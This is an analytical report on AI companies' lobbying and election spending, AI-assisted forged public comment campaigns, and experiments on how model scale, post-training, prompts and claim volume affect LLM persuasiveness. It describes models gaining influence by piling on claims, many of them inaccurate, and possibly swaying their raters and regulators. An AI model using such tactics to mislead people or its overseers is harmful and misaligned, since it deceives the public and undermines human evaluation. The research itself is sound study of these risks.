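AI companies have grown quickly, and so has their political spending. OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023, its first year of federal lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.22 million, almost double the amount a year earlier, while Anthropic's spending almost tripled to $3.53 million, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). From July to September, the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) takes these figures from the companies' filings and notes that each was a company record.

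Spending by older technology companies suggests where lobbying budgets may level off. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). The newcomers are approaching the same range. These sums are small for such companies. Nvidia, for example, is worth about $6 trillion.

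Far more money went into the 2026 midterm elections, most of it through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give to candidates directly. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Two larger networks took opposite sides on regulation. The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

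| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Backers include | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

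The success rates are weak evidence of the money's effect, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Results were mixed in the contests where money might have mattered. Leading the Future's network spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million to help him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

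By then two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Straits Times' *US midterms: Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall* suggests that in some races the heavy spending may have energized the other side. Such a backlash would limit corporate influence, since it gets stronger as the spending becomes more visible. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, so the results are weak evidence that AI money backfired.

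The industry has had mixed results on policy too. It failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI, and the government used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. But in September 2026, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, reached what Trump called a "morally binding" agreement at the White House to regulate themselves, with internal controls and outside audits.

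### Comments by the thousand

Companies have always needed people to write to officials and recruit members of the public to do the same. AI makes the writing cheap. The case that drew the most attention came in June 2025, when the South Coast Air Quality Management District, Southern California's main air pollution regulator, voted on two rules to discourage gas appliances. The rules would have added fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The agency estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

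Southern California's air board usually receives no more than a handful of comments on an item. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing a set of pollution rules, all sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision (*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, 2026).

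It is less certain that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive says it didn't, although he says other clients use the company's AI writing tool. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. These replies show that something went wrong, but they are far too few to estimate how many emails were false.

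The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said they helped turn the tide, but he said it in a sponsored interview that promoted his work. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and one board member who voted against the rules objected to the cost for households. Klink didn't say who paid for the campaign, and federal lobbying disclosures wouldn't settle that because the campaign targeted a regional agency. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules.

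A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business group campaigned against an air quality rule through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI-written letters. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that ten people denied writing letters sent in their names, and that the group denied using AI. The oil company Chevron had given the group $150,000, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The group claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes.

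People can forge public support without AI. KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026) reports that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments on a proposed data center's air permits may have been fraudulent. Some of the people named on letters said canvassers for the project had approached them, and the article gives no sign that AI was involved. AI makes it easy to word each letter differently. Officials can recognize 20,000 copies of a form letter as one campaign, but 20,000 different letters look more like the work of 20,000 people who each cared enough to write.

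Regulators have started to respond. New Mexico now emails commenters so they can confirm or disown the comment. California's SB 1159 forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency, and lets agencies treat messages from AI systems differently from messages from people. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). CiviClick supports the law and says its platform already complies, so the law may do little to stop campaigns like the one that prompted it.

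### Why cheap drafting doesn't buy a meeting

AI can write a thousand letters in the time a lobbyist takes to write one, but officials have no more time to read them. When they receive more letters than they can read, they have to ignore some or give each one less weight. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator behind SB 1159, made a similar point about public meetings: "AI is not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting".

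Lobbyists do more than send letters. *The Polarization Effect of Monopsonistic Lobbying* (2025) describes lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", in which lobbyists supply effort and expertise that make it easier for politicians to work on an issue. AI should make this help cheaper to provide, but also less valuable, because a politician's own staff can ask a model for a briefing or a draft amendment.

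They can't get a relationship with the company or a promise from its executives that way. An AI system could have written every word of the White House agreement, for example, but the companies still needed executives whom the president was willing to meet.

### When a company can hire the model

AI therefore loosens the limits on staff much more than the limits on access. It also lets the same budget pay for more letters, research and conversations with voters. Neither effect increases what the company has at stake, but both may help it obtain more of it.

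If AI gets better at persuading officials or the public as it becomes more capable, companies can buy that ability and become better at capturing regulators, which complicates the comparison between firms and models. Most of the historical record comes from companies that had to rely on human persuaders. AI systems already out-persuade professional canvassers in text conversations, so the record may underestimate what a company could do with them. The companies that develop the models can also use them before anyone else.

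AI capability probably matters most for soft capture. A company can influence a regulator without meeting a senator by providing a free study that the regulator finds convincing and can't easily check, and a more capable model should be better at producing one. The cases in California and New Mexico are about volume, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can make a technical argument more misleading to an expert.

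The opposing view is that cheaper persuasion helps everyone. In Britain, a service called Objector.ai finds grounds for objecting to local building plans and writes the objections, which residents might otherwise need a planning consultant to do. This fits Bombardini's account. If start-up costs keep small groups out of politics, lowering those costs should let more of them in.

But lower costs don't close the gap between groups that were already taking part. Suppose each letter costs $5, a gas company has $100,000 to spend, and a residents' group has $5,000. The company can send 20,000 letters and the residents 1,000. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, the company can send 200,000 and the residents 10,000, so the company can still send 20 times as many.

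Small groups may also lose from the way officials respond. In April 2026, Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals from people refused environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that staff had complained about long AI-written appeals because they risked missing the actual argument. The restriction is mild, since people can still appeal by post or through a web form with a word limit, but one official worried about people who weren't "tech savvy". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, two civil liberties groups opposed California's law because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much to reduce fraud. If agencies trust written comments less, personal access to officials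 becomes more valuable, and large companies already have more of it.

Regulators could benefit more. An agency as short of staff as OSHA could use AI to check a company's calculations or look for studies the company left out. This would help least where only the company has the underlying data, which is often the case with AI developers. The best model for checking those developers' work might also be one of their own.

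## Do larger models persuade people more?

According to the growth premise, a model's influence over its evaluators rises with its capability. Some of the largest experiments on AI influence test a related claim, that larger models are better at changing ordinary people's political opinions. These experiments are only indirect evidence for the premise, because members of the public aren't raters and an opinion about immigration has no correct answer for a model to obscure. But researchers have tested dozens of models of very different sizes this way, so the results give a fairly clear picture of how influence over people changes with scale.

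Most of these experiments measure a *persuasive effect*, the difference in average agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people exposed to a persuasion attempt and people who weren't. If people who read a message average 56 and people who read nothing average 50, the effect is 6 percentage points.

### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues, such as border restrictions and veterans' healthcare. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters each and checked that other assumptions gave similar results. They gave all the open models the same training in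 following instructions, so that differences in post-training wouldn't distort the comparison. Nearly 26,000 Americans then gave their opinion on an issue after reading a model's message, a human researcher's message, or nothing.

A model of average size moved opinion by about 5.8 points, and larger models moved it more. The estimated effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 0.9 points per doubling and 2.9 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion adds as much persuasion as going from 70 million to 700 million, although it takes a hundred times as many extra parameters. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

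Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as sharply diminishing returns, but it is also log-linear growth. Each tenfold increase in model size adds about the same amount of persuasiveness, so the curve looks straight when model size is plotted on a logarithmic scale and flattens on a linear one.

Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the larger models' advantage to coherence. They scored each model from 1 to 3 on whether its messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After adjusting for this score, they found that size no longer had a statistically significant effect. Message length, moral language, emotional language and reading difficulty didn't reliably predict persuasiveness either. Since the best models already had the maximum coherence score, the researchers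 concluded that making models bigger would soon stop making individual messages more persuasive.

That would be saturation, at least for short messages. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the score only measures whether a message is coherent and on topic, so a future model might write better arguments without scoring any higher. The result is more informative about smaller models, where much of the apparent gain from scale came from being able to write a usable message at all.

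The effect of model size on persuasion also varied by issue. Larger models were only slightly more persuasive on affirmative action, where messages had little effect, but their advantage was greater on veterans' healthcare, where readers were easier to persuade. Any single estimate of the effect is therefore an average over the topics the researchers chose.

### Conversations

A model can be more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, because it can answer objections and keep adding material. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults chatted with a model that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive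 with the larger GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

To study scale, the researchers compared 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. They measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. This is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For example, the largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest model in the comparison, Grok 3, used an estimated 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

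Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was similar among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, at 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The second comparison is the cleaner test because little besides the underlying model could explain the differences.

Models post-trained by their own developers gained only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is too wide to rule out either a decline or growth as fast as in the open models, although the slope was significantly lower than the open models' slope. Each developer uses its own methods, which outsiders can't see, and these may raise or lower persuasiveness enough to hide the effect of size.

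The slopes from the two projects are closer than they look, because compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. If a developer increases both tenfold, compute rises a hundredfold, so a slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters is equivalent to about 1.45 points per tenfold increase in compute.

In the conversations, persuasion showed no clear sign of levelling off as models grew. Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve that could level off, but it didn't predict the results significantly better than a straight line. With so few models, they could easily have missed a gentle bend. Some of the 1.83 points may also reflect incoherence in small models, a problem that large models no longer have. The open models started at half a billion parameters, and the slope isn't adjusted for small models that lose track of a conversation.

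### From compute to points of persuasion

Taken at face value, the overall slope gives a simple formula:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times larger the compute is)

Suppose a model has a persuasive effect of 10 points and its developer wants 20. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the developer needs about 6.3 tenfold increases (95% interval 4.7 to 9.3), or roughly two million times as much compute. By this calculation, scale looks like an impractical way to make the model that much more persuasive.

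But developers have tended to multiply their training compute over time. If it grew fourfold every year, the formula would give an increase of about 0.96 points a year, and fivefold growth would give about 1.11. At roughly one point a year, the effect would grow from 10 points to 20 in about a decade, despite sharply diminishing returns to compute.

The estimate is much less certain for the models people mostly use, which have their developers' own post-training. Their slope of 0.32 would mean a gain of only about 0.2 points a year, and the interval includes both a loss of nearly one point a year and a gain of more than one.

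### A better version of the same model

Two versions of GPT-4o complicate any forecast based on compute. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although outside estimates put them at the same scale. By the formula, a gain of that size should take about 160 times as much compute. OpenAI achieved it in under eight months, apparently by changing the model's post-training.

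The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than two larger models. Its effect was 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although those models probably took about 5 and 12 times as much compute to train. If persuasiveness depended only on scale, both would have been more than a point ahead of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to produce such gains on purpose. In one method, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

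Hackenburg and colleagues had more success with a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores replies in a similar way, but it predicts human ratings instead of opinion change, and it uses the scores to train the model that writes the replies. Picking replies this way made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive, but models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that the companies' models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

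Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took around 50 times as much compute to train. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the small model's improvement relied on a large model, because the reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o.

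Later evidence on which kind of post-training works is harder to reconcile. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their version had been modified to refuse fewer requests but still wouldn't reliably follow instructions to be persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites. They next fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, then trained it on pairs of arguments to prefer the more persuasive one. In an experiment with 835 Americans, fine-tuning on arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model, while training on the pairs added almost nothing.

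Hackenburg and colleagues found no gain from imitation and a clear gain from choosing between replies, so the two projects' results differ in the details. The projects also differed in how they trained the models and in whether people had a conversation or just read a text. The smaller experiment is hard to interpret because its GPT-4 texts did no better than neutral ones, whereas GPT-4-Turbo clearly moved opinion in the much larger experiment on single messages. Still, Dalmiere and colleagues add to the evidence that targeted training can change how persuasive a model is without making it bigger.

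### Prompts, personal details and facts

Prompts mattered about as much as training. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt just told the model to be as persuasive as it could, while others recommended a technique such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or listening first and arguing later. The best prompt told the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence, and had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values and listening first both did worse than the basic one.

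Tailoring arguments to each person, a common worry about AI persuasion, made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions details such as age, education and party. None of the tailoring methods they tried added more than a point.

The table compares these gains with the effect of compute. The last column uses the overall slope to calculate how much more compute would, in theory, produce each gain.

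| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Later version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160 times |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Reward model choosing replies, companies' models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Personalization | 0.43 | 1.9 times |

Most of the successful changes led the models to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the prompts and found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect.

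When the models made more claims, they often made more false ones. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate under the prompt to use facts and 78% under the other prompts. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

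The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't predict greater persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. A model that tries to say as much as possible probably just gets more of it wrong.

Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This pattern did not hold among the companies' models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from how developers train models and how people instruct them.

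Combining the most effective conditions gives some idea of what a determined persuader could have achieved in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed, their average effect was 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the claims in the 500 conversations were inaccurate.

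### Do newer models beat older ones?

Companies rarely publish the size of their recent models, so it is hard to tell how size affects their persuasiveness. An alternative is to compare each company's newer models with its older ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. But it included only three to five results per family, from experiments on different topics, so it could have missed a substantial improvement.

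In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le published a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, based on two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models. Participants discussed either a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The main outcome was the percentage of people who changed sides, so the results aren't comparable with shifts on the 0 to 100 scale.

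In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots argued for the immigration policy and against the higher minimum wage. They raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video by a human advocate. They raised opposition to the higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the human video on the minimum wage blank, but an earlier experiment by the same group suggested that a campaign advertisement would have raised opposition by about 6 points.

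Some developers' models consistently persuaded people more than others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues. In the second experiment, in November 2025, its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect overall, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, with xAI's Grok 4 last.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They base this partly on their earlier work with Claude 3.5, which found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. That is suggestive, but they did not test the old and new models in the same experiment.

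Their published figures allow a rough check because Grok 4 appeared in both experiments and can serve as a baseline. The table shows how far ahead of Grok 4 each company's older model was in August and its newer model was in November, on the positions that chatbots argued in both months.

| Company | Older and newer model | Lead on immigration | Lead on minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6, then 12.3 | 3.2, then 6.0 |
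| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | 2.1, then 6.1 | 1.4, then 3.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 0.2, then 3.4 | −1.0, then 3.8 |

The lead grew in all six comparisons, which fits the idea that newer models persuade better. However, chance could explain most of the individual changes, and the comparisons aren't independent because they all rely on the results for Grok 4. The audiences also differed, because the chatbots spoke to people with all kinds of opinions in August but only to people who disagreed with them in November. When Chen and colleagues measured opinion on a five-point scale instead, the lead grew in five of the six comparisons.

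Chen and colleagues also failed to reproduce the advantage of the fact-heavy prompt. On their main measure, it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to take some action, such as signing a petition, and opinions changed more in conversations that did this. The number of sources and statistics in a conversation was barely related to how much opinions changed. Chen and colleagues didn't assign these tactics at random, so their results don't overturn the earlier finding about factual claims. But the results suggest that a prompt that works well on one generation of models may work poorly on the next. An experiment that gives every model the same prompt can therefore understate how persuasive some of them could be.

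The experiments comparing models with expert humans ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included even newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports an average AI effect of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, with Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performing best. This is well above the 9.4-point average from 2025, but the newer experiments used the fact-heavy prompt for every model, had longer conversations, and covered only ten issues. Those choices may explain as much of the rise as better models do.

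Newer models did not always rank higher in those experiments. Import AI's *Superpersuasion; self-sustaining AI; paths to ASI* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.1 alongside Opus 4.6 at the top, ahead of newer models from other companies, such as GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Anthropic's models seem to have kept an advantage in persuasion over other companies' later releases.

### How far the line can be trusted

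One point a year is a reasonable summary of the 2025 data, but a poor forecast. The upper end of the trend line depends on a few models whose size outsiders had to estimate. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied an estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had suggested that ratio. They also note that nobody knows how long investment in compute can keep growing.

The gain in persuasion from larger models must eventually level off, because a group that starts at an average of 50 on a 0-to-100 scale can move at most 50 points. Psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded might make it level off much earlier.

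The estimate could also be too low. GPT-4o's effect was 41% larger in a conversation than in a written message, and another change of format might also raise it without any change to the model. The measure of compute also covers only initial training, so a company that spends more on post-training may produce a much more persuasive model with the same measured compute.

The experiments also paid people to take part. Voters might not choose to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot, so the effect on public opinion could be far smaller. This limitation matters less for raters, whose job is to read what the model writes.

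### Scale and capability

The growth premise concerns capability as a whole, so it is consistent with the finding that post-training matters more than scale. That finding may even make the premise more worrying, since a company can revise its post-training every few months without a larger data centre.

If "capability" includes skill at persuading people, the premise that AI influence grows with capability is true by definition, because a model that persuades better counts as more capable whatever else it can do. Testing the premise requires a measure of capability that excludes persuasion, such as performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

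By that standard, more capable models tend to be more persuasive, but the relationship is loose. The open models with identical post-training became more persuasive as they grew, and each company's newer models seem to do somewhat better than its older ones. General ability is less useful for predicting how persuasive different companies' models will be. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about double the score of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier. Yet Grok 4 was at or near the bottom in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Conversely, the small Llama model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies, but that reward model had learned only to predict changes of opinion, so there is no reason to think it made Llama any better at mathematics.

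## What gives AI its persuasive edge, and is there a ceiling?

Understanding why AI persuades people better than human experts do might show where its persuasiveness will stop growing, which a trend line can't. If its advantage depends on something limited, such as a reader's time, its influence should level off however capable the models become.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in November. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion.

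### AI against champion debaters

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

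The researchers worked hard to help the human experts. The debaters chose the ten issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders in each expert group won up to £1,000. To find talented amateurs, the researchers first held a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants.

| Human persuaders | Number | Background | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
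|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | At least semifinalists in a major competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI led on all ten issues. Among people who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI average.

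### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts but persuaded people only 1.0 point more, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). In conversations from the same experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

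Hackenburg's team also tried slowing the AI down and shortening its replies. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The slowed AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day to bring the average close to the debaters'.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

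AI's lead over champion debaters seems to come from how much it can write in the time allowed, but that can't explain all of its lead over ordinary people. The coached debaters had an effect of 9.7 points, and an AI that matched them would still beat random laypeople by about 5 points. Limiting only how much AI can write would leave it about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

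The experiments probably exaggerated the difference in speed a little. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A campaign worker with ready-made answers would be faster than they were.

### Does each claim count?

Longer messages have room for more facts. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no significant difference between human and AI persuaders.

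Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much. Human warmth didn't make up for a lack of facts. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

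Coaching raised the debaters from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6, and they tied with a slowed AI that made 12, which fits less well with the idea that making more claims is more persuasive. Perhaps each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something besides facts helped them. The number of claims also wasn't randomly assigned, since slowing the AI changed the length and timing of its messages as well.

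*Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. An AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and one version was told to be as brief as it could while still persuading. It wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, with no detectable loss of effect. A version told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments did worse.

This result is only weak evidence against the idea that volume matters, because that idea predicts a small loss here. In Hackenburg's experiment, cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points each time the number halved. At that rate, going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, which is well within the margin of error in *Just the Facts* of about 4 points either way. *Just the Facts* is therefore good evidence that facts matter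 but weak evidence about how many a persuader needs.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, because a fact-heavy prompt helped some models but backfired with GPT-5. The volume explanation may hold only for some models and topics.

Tailoring arguments to the individual is a weaker explanation for AI's persuasive edge. Argyle (2025) compared four types of persuasive AI and found no evidence that customized messages or interaction with the AI did much better than a single generic message. The result on interaction conflicts with the experiments in which conversations clearly persuaded people more than written messages did, but the two lines of research agree on customization.

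### True claims and false ones

Participants in the expert comparison mostly couldn't discount false claims, so a persuader might gain by making up more of them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the participant thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

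Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. The audience hardly noticed the difference, so the pressure to be accurate has to come from whoever trains or deploys the model.

Knowledge of the issue gave people some protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points at the 75th. The difference is modest, but both groups were members of the public. A specialist who rates medical or legal answers may know far more than anyone in the experiment and may have time to look things up, so AI's lead could be much smaller among specialists.

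### How much can one person read?

If AI's edge comes from volume, the reader's time should limit it. At full speed, the AI wrote about 6.5 replies of 294 words per conversation, or 1,900 words, which would take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who spent all 14 minutes of a typical conversation reading could get through about 3,400 words, which gives a rough idea of the limit.

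The AI could also fit more claims into the same number of words. It made one claim every 52 words at full speed, but one every 29 words when it had to be brief. At the second rate, it would make about 115 claims in 3,400 words, roughly three times as many as it did. If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points, its effect would rise from about 13 points to about 17.

That would be a fairly low ceiling, and it is probably still too high for a short chat, because few people can take in 115 claims in a row and some would stop reading. But the ceiling rises with reading time. Someone who reads for an hour can get through four times as many claims as someone who reads for 15 minutes, although they also have more time to check them.

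The calculation assumes that each claim adds a little persuasion, and reading time is a reliable cap only if that is true. Hackenburg's team mention two other possibilities, and their data can't show which explanation is right. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that appeals to a particular reader. A better model might find that argument straight away, so reading time would hardly limit it. The other is that people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, which they can do without reading most of it.

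Choosing replies well may help AI persuade people. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, open models became more persuasive when a reward model picked their replies.

AI can say less in a spoken conversation than in a written one, because people talk more slowly than they read, but it can still persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice model that took the "not far enough" side of a debate moved opinion by 0.96 on a scale from −5 to 5, while a model on the "too far" side moved it by only 0.38. Nobody has yet compared voice models with expert speakers the way Hackenburg's team compared text models with debaters.

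### Getting people to act, and what is left months later

AI was also better at persuading people to give away real money. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

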